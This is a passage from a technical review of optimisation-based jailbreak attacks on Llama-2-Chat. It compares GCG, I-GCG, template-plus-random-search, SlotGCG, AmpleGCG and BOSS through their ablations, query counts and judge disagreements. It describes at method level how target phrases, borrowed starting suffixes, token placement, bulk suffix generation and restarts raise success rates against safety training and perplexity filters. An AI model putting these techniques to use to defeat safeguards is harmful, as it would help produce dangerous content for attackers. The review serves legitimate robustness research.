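The published results don't show whether the template is necessary. They are compatible with *b* = 0, in which case the template would be necessary and could be credited with all 100 points, and with *b* = 100, in which case it would be unnecessary but might still save time. The evidence for self-transfer is better, because one comparison keeps the template and the search and adds only the borrowed suffix, for a gain of 50 points. That figure applies only when the template is used. Without it, the gain from self-transfer would be *b* − *a*.

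Several further runs would have settled most of this.

| Missing run on Llama-2-Chat | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Random search without the template | Whether the template contributed to the 50% |
| Random search and self-transfer without the template | Whether the 100% depends on the template |
| Template and borrowed suffix, with no further search | How much the search on each new request adds |
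| Template and random search on the 13B and 70B models | Whether self-transfer was as necessary on the larger models |
| GCG with the template | Whether the wording around the request held GCG back |
| GCG with the template and a borrowed suffix | Whether gradients help or hinder once everything else is equal |

The template's effect is hard to isolate because the one-word target, "Sure", depends on the template. A run without the template would probably need GCG's longer target, or it might fail simply because the model went off topic after "Sure". The study changed the template and the objective together, so a fair test would have to vary them separately.

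In the paper's appendix, Andriushchenko and colleagues come closest to a template ablation by testing a second template, which gives the model an example of a harmful answer to imitate instead of a list of rules. Like the main template, it scored 0% on Llama-2-Chat when used alone. With random search and self-transfer, it reached 76% on the 7B model and 88% on the 13B model, as judged by GPT-4. The main template reached 100% on both, succeeding on 12 more of the 50 requests on the 7B model and 6 more on the 13B model.

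This shows that the wording matters even when each template fails by itself, and that the main template isn't the only one that works. But the second template came with a different target word, "Step", so the comparison changes two things at once. GPT-4's scores for it are also in some doubt, because the judge that looks for stock refusal phrases counted only 16% and 54% as successes. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the main template forbids much of the wording that this judge looks for and the second template doesn't. The choice of template mattered more on GPT-4o and on R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG. On both, random search with the main template mostly failed, and a different template led to 100% success.

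Other researchers have since run an experiment similar to the missing GCG runs. In an ablation on 50 requests, *Boosting Jailbreak Transferability for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that plain GCG broke the 7B Llama-2-Chat on 46% of them, and GCG with a template on 80%. The template also cut the average number of steps from 540 to 280. Two other changes to the search, each tested alone, raised the success rate by only 2 and 10 points. The template differs from the one in the adaptive random search study, but the experiment isolates the effect of a template because it adds one to GCG and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

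*TASO* (2025) describes an attack that alternates between revising the template and searching for a suffix. On HarmBench, it reached a success rate of 88.0% against the 7B model, compared with 43.9% for GCG, which searches only for a suffix, and 36.6% for the best attack that writes only readable prompts. These results suggest that wording and a suffix can be far more effective together than either is alone, although the methods' budgets differ. They don't show how well a fixed template would work, because *TASO* revises its template during the attack.

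A better starting point seems to help gradient search as well. *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (2024), the report of a jailbreaking competition, lists a GCG variant whose success rate on the 7B model rose from 66% to 91% when it started from suffixes that had already worked.

These experiments used different requests and judges, and none gave GCG the template and starting suffix that Andriushchenko and colleagues used. Still, they make it unlikely that random search beat GCG because it is a better search method. With a template and no borrowed suffix, random search reached 50% in one test and GCG reached 80% in another. The 87-point difference on JailbreakBench probably comes mostly from the prompt wording and starting suffix used with each search.

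## Ablation experiments on improved gradient search

In May 2024, a month after the random search study, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* that an attack can reach 100% on Llama-2-Chat without a long prompt template, which the earlier study had left open. They made three changes to GCG and jailbroke the 7B model on all 50 requests in their AdvBench set. Their method, I-GCG, keeps GCG's gradients and puts no template around the requests. It is the second of the two attacks that ended the model's reputation for resisting jailbreaks in 2024.

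Jia and colleagues also ran an ablation, testing GCG with each change switched on by itself. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) later published a revised version of the paper under the same title, with more runs and one different figure in the ablation.

### The three changes

The first change is to the target phrase. A model can write GCG's agreeing opening and still refuse in the next sentence, so Jia and colleagues added a clause in which the model describes its own output as harmful. The longer target is harder to reach, but a refusal is presumably less likely to follow it.

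The wording of the clause added to the target seems to affect the attack's success rate. In the 2025 version of their paper, Jia and colleagues tested different wordings in the full I-GCG attack. Without an added clause, the success rate was 92%. It rose to 100% with every wording that called the output harmful or risky, and with two that promised not to refuse. It fell to 86% and 88% with two clauses that called the answer safe, so making the target longer isn't enough to improve the attack.

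The second change lets the search replace several tokens per step. I-GCG takes the seven best single-token candidates, rather than only the best one, and merges them one after another, so the first merged candidate has the best replacement, the second has the best two, and so on up to seven. It then scores the merged candidates as well and keeps the one with the lowest loss. This adds less than 2% to the time per step.

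Merging only partly fixes GCG's difficulty in finding tokens that help only in combination. It combines the replacements that did best individually, so it would rarely include a pair of tokens that are each useless alone.

The third change is the starting point. Jia and colleagues noticed that GCG's loss fell quickly on requests about fraud and slowly on requests for pornography, so they ran the search on one easy request for up to 1,000 steps and started all the other searches from the resulting suffix. Self-transfer in random search uses the same idea, and the two groups developed it at about the same time. Starting from suffixes found on other types of request also led to 100% success, but the searches took longer.

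### What each change added

The table shows the ablation on the 7B model. The two versions of the paper agree except on the mean number of iterations (steps of the search) for the starting point.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean iterations, 2024 | Mean iterations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 | 510 |
| GCG with the new target phrase | 82% | 955 | 955 |
| GCG with multi-token updates | 72% | 418 | 418 |
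| GCG with the borrowed starting point | 68% | 64 | 180 |
| All three changes | 100% | 55 | 55 |

Applied individually, the three changes raise GCG's 54% success rate by 28, 18 and 14 points. These gains total 60 points, but the rate can rise by only 46, so at least two of the changes must have solved some of the same requests.

It is fairer to compare how many failures each change leaves. GCG fails on 46% of the requests, and the three changes cut this to 18%, 28% and 32%. If each removed the same proportion of failures whatever else was switched on, all three together would leave

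46% × (18/46) × (28/46) × (32/46) ≈ 7.6%

or about four requests out of 50. In fact none were left, so the changes worked together at least as well as this simple model predicts.

The 2025 version also reports success rates for the full attack with one change left out. The rate is 82% without the borrowed starting point and 92% without the new target phrase, the latter figure coming from the wording test. Leaving out the starting point therefore lowers the success rate more than leaving out the target phrase, which changes how the improvements rank.

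| Change | Points gained when added to plain GCG | Points gained when added last |
|---|---|---|
| Target phrase | 28 | 8 |
| Multi-token updates | 18 | not reported |
| Starting point | 14 | 18 |

Jia and colleagues concluded that the target phrase contributes more to the success rate, while the other two changes contribute more to speed. This holds when each change is added to plain GCG on its own, but when each is added last, the starting point raises the success rate more than the target phrase does. The effect of multi-token updates depends even more on the order. They add 24 points to the success rate of a search that already has the starting point, but nothing to one that already has the target phrase.

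The two versions together cover seven of the eight possible combinations of the three changes. The missing one has the target phrase and the starting point but not multi-token updates. If it would score between 82% and 100%, then averaged over the six possible orders of adding the changes, the target phrase contributes 16 to 19 points, the starting point 14 to 17, and multi-token updates 10 to 16, so none of them is clearly the main cause.

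### What the iteration counts include

The mean of 510 iterations for GCG must include the failed searches, which ran to the limit of 1,000, so it overstates how long a typical successful search took. One iteration took 5.4 seconds, and 510 iterations on each of 50 requests would take 38.3 hours, exactly the total that Jia and colleagues report. Failures on 46% of the requests contribute 460 to the mean, so when GCG did find a suffix, it usually did so quickly, after about 93 iterations on average.

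The same arithmetic explains the discrepancy in the starting-point row. Searches that began from a borrowed suffix were limited to 500 iterations, and 32% of them failed. Those failures alone add 160 iterations to the mean, so the mean of 64 in the 2024 version can't include them at full length. The mean of 180 in the 2025 version can, which implies that successful searches took about 29 iterations on average. The 180 figure also matches the reported total of 13.5 hours.

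The borrowed suffix made successful searches much faster, cutting their average from about 93 iterations to 29. But part of the drop in the overall average from 510 to 180 comes from the lower iteration limit, because each failed search ran for half as many iterations. The lower limit may also have hidden some of the gain in success rate. The search reached 68% with half as many iterations allowed as plain GCG, and some of the failures might have succeeded with another 500.

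The average of 955 iterations for the target phrase is odd. With a limit of 1,000, the successful searches would have averaged about 945 iterations, so nearly all of them would have succeeded just before the limit. It seems more likely that this run had a higher limit or that the program checked for success less often. If the limit was higher, some of the 28 points may be due to the longer search.

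With all three changes, no search failed, so failures did not inflate the mean. The 50 searches took 4.2 hours altogether, or about five minutes per request. This excludes the search for the first suffix, which could take up to another hour and a half.

### Why the starting point mattered more in random search

A borrowed suffix raised random search's success rate from 50% to 100%, but raised GCG's only from 54% to 68%. The 100% cap doesn't explain GCG's smaller gain, because both searches failed on about half of the requests without the borrowed suffix.

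Random search probably depends more on its starting point than gradient-based search does because, with no gradient to guide it, it can't move as far from that point.

Random search also uses the same one-word target for every request, while GCG's target changes with the request, so a GCG suffix borrowed from another request was optimized for a partly wrong target. The template may add to this difference, because random search places its suffix in the same few hundred words every time, while GCG attaches it to a short request that changes completely. No published run varies these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most.

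Jia and colleagues compared the two attacks without borrowed suffixes and reported success rates of 82% for I-GCG and 50% for random search. They took this as evidence for their other techniques. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradients, because the attacks differed in other ways. Random search used a template and tried one candidate per iteration for up to 10,000 iterations, while I-GCG used a different target and scored 256 candidates per iteration.

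The ablation may also not have isolated the effect of the starting point. Jia and colleagues describe finding the first suffix with I-GCG itself, which already uses the new target phrase. The example suffixes they print for three different requests have almost the same second half, which contains fragments of that phrase. A borrowed suffix may therefore carry a garbled instruction to use the desired opening, as well as giving the search a head start. If the starting-point run used such a suffix, its 14 points include some of the target phrase's effect.

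In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of stating the desired opening in plain words in the prompt. They searched for one shared 100-token string on 20 HarmBench requests, tried it on 200, and repeated the experiment three times. The table gives the average success rates and standard deviations across the three repeats for the 7B Llama-2-Chat.

| | Whole target scored | Only the first tokens scored |
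|---|---|---|
| No instruction in the prompt | 50.8% ± 14.7 | 20.7% ± 7.6 |
| Prompt states the desired opening | 81.7% ± 1.2 | 77.8% ± 1.5 |

A short target worked badly by itself, but almost as well as the long one once the prompt contained the instruction. This supports the explanation that random search could target a single word because its template specified the rest. It also suggests that GCG had difficulty partly because it had to force an opening that the model would not naturally use, even when complying. Yang and colleagues' new method also moved the searched tokens from the end of the prompt to the beginning, so the instruction may not account for all of the improvement.

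### Moving the tokens

GCG and I-GCG both put the searched tokens after the request. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is the best place. They inserted five tokens at every possible position in each of 50 AdvBench requests, ran 100 steps of GCG on the 7B Llama-2-Chat, and compared the final losses. Placing the tokens at the end never gave the lowest loss.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the end is one position among many. If 15 positions were equally likely to be best for each request, the end would be best for about three of 50 requests on average, and there would be a 3% chance that it was never best. The full attack gives better evidence that position matters.

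SlotGCG first puts a probe token in every gap in the request and measures how much attention each probe receives just before the model begins its answer. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others, and in the pilot test, positions with more attention tended to end with a lower loss. SlotGCG distributes 20 tokens over the gaps in proportion to a score based on these weights, then runs GCG on them as usual. Choosing the positions adds about 0.2 seconds.

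The success rate rose from 52% with ordinary GCG to 80% on the 7B model, and from 58% to 78% on the 13B model. Jeong and colleagues also applied the placement to three variants of GCG, and each reached 90% on the 7B model. The placement helped most on the Llama models, where the suffix search had often failed. On Vicuna and Mistral, which GCG already broke easily, it made little difference and sometimes lowered the success rate.

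SlotGCG reduced the mean number of iterations on the 7B model to 41, from 138 for GCG. The 138 is not comparable with the 510 that Jia and colleagues report for GCG, partly because each step tested 512 candidates, twice as many as in the I-GCG experiments. The 138 also counts only successful searches. With 48% of searches failing at the limit of 500 iterations, a mean over all requests would be at least 240. Counting each failure as 500 iterations gives means of about 312 for GCG and 132 for SlotGCG. SlotGCG is still more than twice as fast, but the improvement is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

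Jeong and colleagues found that some of SlotGCG's attacks failed because the search stopped too early. The program ended the search as soon as GPT-4 accepted an answer, sometimes a marginal one, and a person then checked the result. When they added a defence that randomly alters the prompt, SlotGCG's success rate rose from 80% to 86%, apparently because the defence blocked weak jailbreaks and forced the search to continue.

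It is unclear why the placement works. Jeong and colleagues attribute it to attention, but scattering tokens through a request also breaks up its wording, which may make the request harder for the model to recognise as harmful. In their tests, successful attacks with tokens at random positions also reached a lower loss than standard GCG, so some of the benefit may come from spreading the tokens out.

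### How much weight the numbers can bear

In the I-GCG ablation, the three changes, each tested on its own, raised the number of successful requests by 14, 9 and 7 out of 50. Luck affects both the search and the choice of requests, but each row gives only one success rate, with no repeats. GCG's results can vary widely between runs, as shown by the spread of nearly 15 points either way in Yang and colleagues' first cell. That spread probably exaggerates the problem for I-GCG, because Yang and colleagues used one string for all 200 requests, so a single unlucky search affected every result. Jia and colleagues searched separately for each request, so the luck partly cancels out.

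Jia and colleagues came close to repeating their test of multi-token updates. They ran GCG with and without these updates, using four different sizes for the shortlist of replacement tokens. The success rate ranged from 42% to 54% without the updates and from 68% to 74% with them, and the gain was at least 18 points at every size. The main ablation uses the size at which standard GCG did best, so the gain is unlikely to be an accident of one run or the result of a deliberately weak baseline.

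Other baselines are harder to trust. On the 13B Llama-2-Chat, Jia and colleagues report a 30% success rate for GCG, while Jeong and colleagues report 58%, although both used 50 AdvBench requests. I-GCG's 100% is therefore a gain of either 70 or 42 points, depending on the baseline. The disagreement is even larger on JailbreakBench, where Jia and colleagues report 44% for GCG on 50 requests with the 7B model, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues got 3% on all 100.

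New attacks also score lower when other researchers run them. In the comparison by Jeong and colleagues, an attack called I-GCG reaches only 62% on the 7B model. They cite *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, by Li, Hao and colleagues, as its source, but the setting they list, with seven candidates merged per step, matches the method of Jia and colleagues. They may have run only the multi-token updates, without the borrowed suffix or the new target phrase. In that case, their 62% should be compared with the 72% in the original ablation, and the gain over GCG shrinks from 18 points to 10.

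These problems cast doubt on the size of the improvement much more than on whether I-GCG works. I-GCG also reached 100% success on 50 requests from HarmBench and 50 from JailbreakBench. A working suffix is much easier to check than a baseline's failure, which depends on how well someone ran the older attack. Researchers proposing a new method have little reason to spend weeks improving the old one.

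## What more steps, restarts and attempts contribute

The attacks of 2024 might have broken Llama-2-Chat simply by trying harder. An attacker can run more search steps for one suffix, restart the search more times for the same request, or try more finished prompts on the model. Papers often count all of these as "queries", although they take different amounts of computation. A search step needs only the probability of an opening phrase, while testing a finished prompt requires a full answer and a verdict from the judge.

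Average query counts can also mislead. The JailbreakBench leaderboard, run by Chao and colleagues, lists an average of 12.8 million queries for GCG on the 7B Llama-2-Chat protected by a filter that blocks gibberish. That is 50 times GCG's budget for one request, probably because the leaderboard divides the queries from all searches, including the failed ones, by the small number that succeeded.

### Counting candidate evaluations

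The older attack, GCG, used more candidate evaluations than the newer one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test that ran Zou and colleagues' code for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or about 256,000 evaluations per request. This matches the figure Mehrotra and colleagues list for GCG. Chao and colleagues list 5,120 for their 2023 test, which would be only ten steps at 512 candidates per step. That is hard to believe, since the successful GCG searches run by Jia and colleagues took about 93 steps on average.

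Random search scores one candidate per iteration, so a full run makes 10,000 evaluations and ten such runs make 100,000. The table compares the attacks on the 7B model using 50 AdvBench requests. For the two gradient attacks, the evaluation count is the mean number of steps times the number of candidates scored per step.

| Attack | Evaluations per request | Share of the cost of the first suffix | Success rate |
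|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Jia and colleagues | about 131,000 on average, at most 256,000 | none | 54% |
| I-GCG, Jia and colleagues | about 14,000 on average | at most about 5,000 | 100% |
| Template and random search | at most 10,000 per run | none | 50% |
| Template, random search and self-transfer | at most 10,000 | about 2,000 if the first suffix took ten full runs | 100% |

Both attacks that reached 100% used far fewer evaluations than GCG, so raw search effort can't explain the reversal.

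Counting the search for the first suffix doesn't change this. Andriushchenko and colleagues don't report how many iterations they needed to find the suffix they reused, but their limit was ten runs of 10,000 iterations. Spread over 50 requests, that adds 2,000 evaluations per request. They may also have searched on several requests before one worked. Even if they ran one full search on every request before reusing anything, the total would be at most 20,000 evaluations per request, less than a tenth of GCG's budget. This count excludes their manual tuning of the template on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they don't quantify.

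Differences in search effort also can't explain how much GCG's own results vary. With the same limit of 256,000 evaluations, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests in Jia and colleagues' test, 20% in a test described below, and 2% in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which used JailbreakBench. Some reruns used fewer evaluations. The GCG baseline in *Breadth Beats Depth*, a 2026 study discussed at the end of this section, scored 128 candidates per step, a quarter of the standard number, for 500 steps. It succeeded on 43.7% of requests, but its prompt included an instruction that plain GCG lacks.

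### Comparing the computation itself

The number of candidate evaluations is only a rough measure of how much computation an attack uses. The template adds several hundred words to every prompt that random search scores, so each evaluation takes more computation than one of GCG's. If it takes three times as much, one full run of random search is equivalent to 30,000 of GCG's evaluations, and ten runs to 300,000, slightly more than GCG's whole budget. But Andriushchenko and colleagues needed only one run per request on the 7B model.

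A failed random search may take longer than a failed GCG search, even though it makes far fewer evaluations. GCG can score hundreds of candidates at once, but random search must score each candidate before choosing the next. On one A100, GCG takes about 20 minutes per request on a 7B model, while a full run of random search on the 8B Llama 3 would take about 52 minutes at its measured speed. The difference hardly matters with a borrowed suffix, because most searches then end within about a minute.

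Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, avoided both problems by counting floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a processor performs. They ran several attacks in one benchmark based on HarmBench, with Meta's safety system prompt in place. GCG succeeded on 36% of requests with the 7B Llama-2-Chat and 28% with the 13B model, while the template with random search succeeded on 82% and 96%. They found that the template with random search was also the most efficient of the attacks, measured by operations.

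This comparison rules out greater computation as the reason random search did better. It doesn't hold computation strictly equal, because each attack kept its own stopping rule and some stopped well before using their full budget. It also doesn't show whether the search, the template or the starting suffix made the difference, since GCG ran without the template.

Boreiko and colleagues also tested whether the attacks depended on strings that almost never occur in real text. They counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of text, then blocked any prompt with a stretch of eight tokens whose pairs were too rare, using a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. The original GCG and random search suffixes almost never passed. When they restricted both searches to text that would pass, random search still succeeded on 63% of requests with the 7B model and 91% with the 13B model,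 compared with 24% and 19% for GCG. The restriction weakened both attacks, but the gap between them stayed about as large as before.

### Trying the same request again

Restarts mattered a great deal for one attack that needs no suffix. Zeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using human persuasion techniques. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, these prompts succeeded on 46% of requests on the 7B Llama-2-Chat with one attempt and 92% with ten, an increase that came entirely from trying again. Even one attempt did much better than PAIR, which succeeded on 10% although it was allowed dozens of queries per request. The quality of the rewriting must account for that difference.

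If every attempt had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten of them would have succeeded on

1 − (1 − 0.46)¹⁰ ≈ 99.8%

of the requests. On a set of 50 requests, that would almost certainly mean no failures at all. A success rate of 92% means four failures.

This is probably because some requests are much harder than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy requests, then make slow progress on the rest. For example, suppose that attempts never succeed on 8% of requests and each attempt succeeds half the time on the other 92%. One attempt would then succeed on 0.92 × 0.5 = 46% of requests, and ten would succeed on 0.92 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 92%. This simple model fits both numbers.

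The 8% of requests that survived ten attempts may not be impossible. A model in which the chance of success varies smoothly from request to request, following a beta distribution, fits the two numbers just as well as one in which those 8% are impossible. The beta model predicts a success rate of about 96% after 20 attempts, while the other predicts that it would still be 92%. Ten attempts are too few to tell them apart. The rewriting model may also have produced similar prompts each time, in which case the attempts weren't independent and a request could survive all ten without being especially hard.

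Andriushchenko and colleagues saw a similar shortfall when they sent Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model, prompts with a suffix found on GPT-4 and sampled a new answer each time. The success rate was 2% with one attempt, 12% with ten and 48% with 100. Independent attempts with a 2% chance each would have given 18% with ten and 87% with 100. The same method got 0% on Claude 3 Opus, even with 100 attempts. Restarts multiply an attack's existing chance of success, so they help little when that chance is close to zero.

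Most tests of Llama-2-Chat use greedy decoding, so sending the same prompt again gives the same answer. Extra attempts therefore help only if the attacker changes the prompt, and a suffix search produces many different prompts as a by-product.

### The suffix with the lowest loss

Standard GCG generates many candidate suffixes but submits only the one with the lowest loss at the end of the run. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) tested trying every candidate instead. They ran GCG on the 7B Llama-2-Chat for 1,000 steps, with 256 candidates per step, using 30 requests from AdvBench. The lowest-loss suffix worked on 20% of the requests, but at least one candidate worked on 77%. For each request they broke this way, they found an average of about 12,000 different working suffixes, or about 5% of all the candidates.

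The search was the same in both cases, so for more than half of the requests, GCG had generated a working suffix but submitted one that failed.

Liao and Sun explain this by noting that the loss scores each token of the agreeing opening as if the model had already written the ones before it. Once a sentence begins with "Sure, here is", the rest is easy to predict, so a suffix can get a low total loss while the first word remains unlikely. When the model then writes its own answer, it starts with a refusal and never reaches the part that the suffix had made probable.

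Here is an example with invented numbers and a target of 20 tokens:

| | Log-probability of the first token | Log-probability of each later token | Total loss | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | −2.0 | −0.01 | 2.19 | 0.14 |
| Suffix B | −0.4 | −0.15 | 3.25 | 0.67 |

GCG would choose suffix A because its loss is lower, but the model would probably refuse. With suffix B, the model would produce the first word of the agreeing opening and then probably continue with the rest.

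Random search largely avoids this mistake because it scores only the first word. It also stops when the judge accepts an answer, so it doesn't have to rely on the score to choose a suffix. Stopping this way makes success rates harder to compare across papers, because a program that checks the model's answers during the search gets many chances to succeed, while one that submits only its final suffix gets one, even if both evaluate the same number of candidates.

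Trying every candidate also takes much more computation than the search alone, because the model has to write up to 100 tokens for each one and a judge has to assess the result. In a larger test, Liao and Sun list the same 122 hours for standard GCG and for the version that tried 192,000 suffixes per request, a figure that apparently covers only the search.

### Generating suffixes in bulk

Liao and Sun's solution was AmpleGCG, a language model that writes suffixes. They fine-tuned the base Llama 2 7B model on successful suffixes for 318 requests. AmpleGCG can write 200 different suffixes for a new request in about four seconds, and the attacker tries them one by one.

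The AmpleGCG paper tested its method on 100 other AdvBench requests, chosen to be difficult. For 56 of them, every candidate from a separate GCG search had failed. Standard GCG succeeded on 1% of this test set, and trying 192,000 candidates per request raised that to 16%. AmpleGCG reached 83% with 50 suffixes per request and 99% with 200. It must therefore have succeeded on at least 55 of the 56 requests where the exhaustive version of GCG had failed, using about a thousandth as many attempts.

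In this test too, a single suffix optimised on 25 requests did better than the separate searches. The suffix with the lowest loss had a success rate of 39%, and trying 257 suffixes saved from the same shared search raised the rate to 94%. Much of AmpleGCG's advantage over the separate searches may therefore come from making several hundred attempts and from learning across many requests, which a shared search also does.

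Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, trained an improved version on about five million successful suffixes instead of 58,000. They also rechecked the original because its judge, the model Beaver-Cost, had counted some harmless answers as jailbreaks, including one that only explained a piece of code in the suffix. Their stricter test counted an answer as a jailbreak only if both Beaver-Cost and the HarmBench judge classified it as one. The table combines the results from both papers for the 7B Llama-2-Chat.

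| Suffixes tried per request | AmpleGCG, one judge | AmpleGCG, both judges | AmpleGCG-Plus, one judge | AmpleGCG-Plus, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 100 | 93% | 81% | 96% | 90% |
| 200 | 99% | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 400 | 99% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 100% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

With both judges, doubling the attempts from 100 to 200 raised the original AmpleGCG's success rate by nine points, and doubling them again raised it by only three. Some requests are also harder to break than others here. With 50 suffixes per request, Liao and Sun found that an average of 4.46 worked, or about 9%. If every suffix had a 9% chance on every request, 50 of them would break about 99% of the requests, but they broke only 83%.

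A judge's mistakes also matter more when an attack makes many attempts, because one false success is enough to count the request as broken. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in 200 as a success, then 200 independent harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. This is why the drop from 99% to 90% under the stricter test matters, and why measuring success after hundreds of attempts requires a more accurate judge than measuring it after one.

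The low compute per request also excludes the preparation. To collect training data, Liao and Sun ran GCG on 445 requests, which at 256,000 candidates each comes to about 114 million evaluations. Spread over the 100 test requests, that would be more than a million each, so AmpleGCG takes little compute per request only for an attacker who uses it on thousands of requests or downloads the finished model. The number of attempts is less of an obstacle on Llama-2-Chat because anyone can run the model privately and discard the failures, whereas a company that hosts a chatbot could notice someone sending it 200 lines of gibberish.

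### Many short searches or one long one

An attacker with a fixed number of search steps can use them all in one search or divide them among several. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared one search of 500 steps with BOSS, a method that divides the same total. BOSS runs ten searches of 30 steps each, keeps the four most promising suffixes, and continues each for another 50 steps. It then chooses the best suffix from all fourteen results.

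Xiao and colleagues searched for one shared suffix on 20 HarmBench requests and tested it on 200. They ran most of the searches on the 7B Llama-2-Chat and repeated each experiment three times. On that model, BOSS raised the average success rate of GCG from 43.7% to 78.7%, of I-GCG from 29.8% to 66.8%, and of Yang and colleagues' method from 64.3% to 82.7%. These gains are far larger than the variation between repeats, which was at most 3.5 points in these results.

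Besides adding the breadth credited in the title, BOSS changes how the program picks a suffix. It prioritizes suffixes with a low loss on as many of the 20 requests as possible, then ranks those by a combination of the average loss and the loss on the hardest half. Two partial versions show how much this rule matters for GCG. Both run the short searches, but each uses the new rule for one of the two selections and the average loss for the other.

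| Version | Success rate with GCG |
|---|---|
| One long search | 43.7% |
| Short searches, new rule for choosing which to continue | 55.0% |
| Short searches, new rule for choosing the final suffix | 65.2% |
| Short searches, new rule for both | 78.7% |

Xiao and colleagues don't report a test that runs the short searches but uses the average loss for both selections, which would isolate the effect of breadth. If the new rule helps at each stage, that test would score below 55%, and breadth alone would account for less than a third of the 35-point gain. With Yang and colleagues' method, using the new rule only for the final choice gave 62.8%, slightly worse than the single long search. These results fit Liao and Sun's finding that the lowest loss poorly predicts which suffix will work, but they are weaker evidence that more starting points help.

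Xiao and colleagues varied the number of starting searches while keeping the total at 500 steps. More than one start was usually better, and results often peaked at about ten. But they measured success by transferring the suffixes to seven other models, including Vicuna, Mistral and GPT-3.5, so the experiment doesn't show the best number for Llama-2-Chat. The reported time saving is also puzzling, because BOSS took 195 minutes with GCG and the single search took 471, although both used 500 steps.

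They also ran the search on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, and tested the resulting suffixes on Llama-2-Chat. With BOSS, GCG's success rate there rose from 6.5% to 17.0%. The standard deviations in that table are placeholders, according to its caption, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs.

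## How judges, system prompts and small samples change the numbers

GCG's success rate on the 7B Llama-2-Chat depends heavily on who runs the test. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists five published figures for AdvBench: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. In the side-by-side test on JailbreakBench, GCG got 3%. If the judge or a setting in the test program can change GCG's score this much, it may also explain part of the gap between GCG and the attacks that reached 100%.

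### Five figures for one attack

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis think the spread probably comes from the randomness of GCG's search. Randomness can't be the whole explanation if each request gets its own search, because good and bad luck then largely cancel out. The four figures below 88% span 44 percentage points. With a true success rate of 50%, results on 100 requests have a standard deviation of 5 points, and two such tests differ by more than 20 points only about one time in 200.

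The 88% is comparable with the other figures only if they also measure a shared suffix. It is the rate at which one suffix worked on the 25 requests used to find it, and Zou and colleagues got only 56% with a separate suffix for each request. The list omits the judge, number of steps, number of requests and system prompt for all five figures. A single run on 50 or 100 requests can't produce 23.7%, so that figure must come from a set of another size or an average over several runs.

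The search for a shared suffix depends much more on luck. In *AttnGCG*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024) point out that this search adds requests one at a time, so if it fails on the first, it never reaches the others. They therefore ran it ten times on the 7B model and kept the best suffix, which worked on 96% of the 25 requests used in the search and 87% of 100 others, with GPT-4 as judge. Zou and colleagues reported similar rates, 88% and 84%, using a looser standard, so lenient judging probably didn't inflate their figures much, although keeping the best of ten runs does favour the attack.

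GCG's results vary just as much on a newer model. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, it succeeded less than about 7% of the time, about as often as no attack at all. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, reported 77% for GCG on the same model. The first test used suffixes of ten tokens, half the standard length, and stopped after 100 steps without improvement. It also judged only one answer per request, while the second test judged an answer after every step and counted a request as broken if any of those answers succeeded. The two tests also used different requests and judges.

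### Four judges, one set of answers

Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the answers from their full attack with four judges: GPT-4, a list of stock refusal phrases, Llama 3 70B with the JailbreakBench instructions, and Llama Guard 2, a later version of Meta's safety classifier.

| Judge | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal phrases | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
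| Llama Guard 2 | 88% | 92% | 90% |

On the 7B model, the list of phrases rejected five of the 50 answers and Llama Guard 2 rejected six. Even if these two rejected entirely different answers, all four judges accepted the same 39 of the 50, or 78%.

The 100% success rate with GPT-4 as judge is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search continued until GPT-4 gave an answer a 10, which it could do by mistake. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked the answers by hand and found that fewer than 5% of the successes GPT-4 counted were false, except on Claude 2.1, where about 20% were. They print two of those false successes, in which the model agreed to the request but copied the outline from the prompt template without filling it in. GPT-4 and the list of phrases both accepted these empty answers, so two judges can agree and still be wrong.

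The agreement of Llama 3 70B is better evidence, since it had no influence on when the search stopped. It accepted every answer that GPT-4 had accepted, on all ten models in the comparison. That makes it harder to believe the explanation that Andriushchenko and colleagues give for their attack's lower score on JailbreakBench, where it fell to 90%. They say that Llama 3 70B is stricter than GPT-4. But if it rejected one in ten of the answers that GPT-4 accepts, the chance of it accepting all 50 answers from the 7B model would be

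0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

The requests in JailbreakBench are a more likely reason. Some may lead to borderline answers on which the two judges disagree, or the search may have failed on a few. The attack scored 89% on Vicuna, almost the same as on Llama-2-Chat, although Vicuna hardly resists jailbreaks at all. The missing ten points therefore probably have little to do with Llama-2-Chat's safety training.

### Whether a stricter judge explains the 3%

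Andriushchenko and colleagues also attribute GCG's 3% to the stricter judge. This could be right if GCG produced many answers that open with agreement and then refuse. Those answers would count as jailbreaks under a check for refusal phrases in the opening, but not under a model's evaluation of the whole answer.

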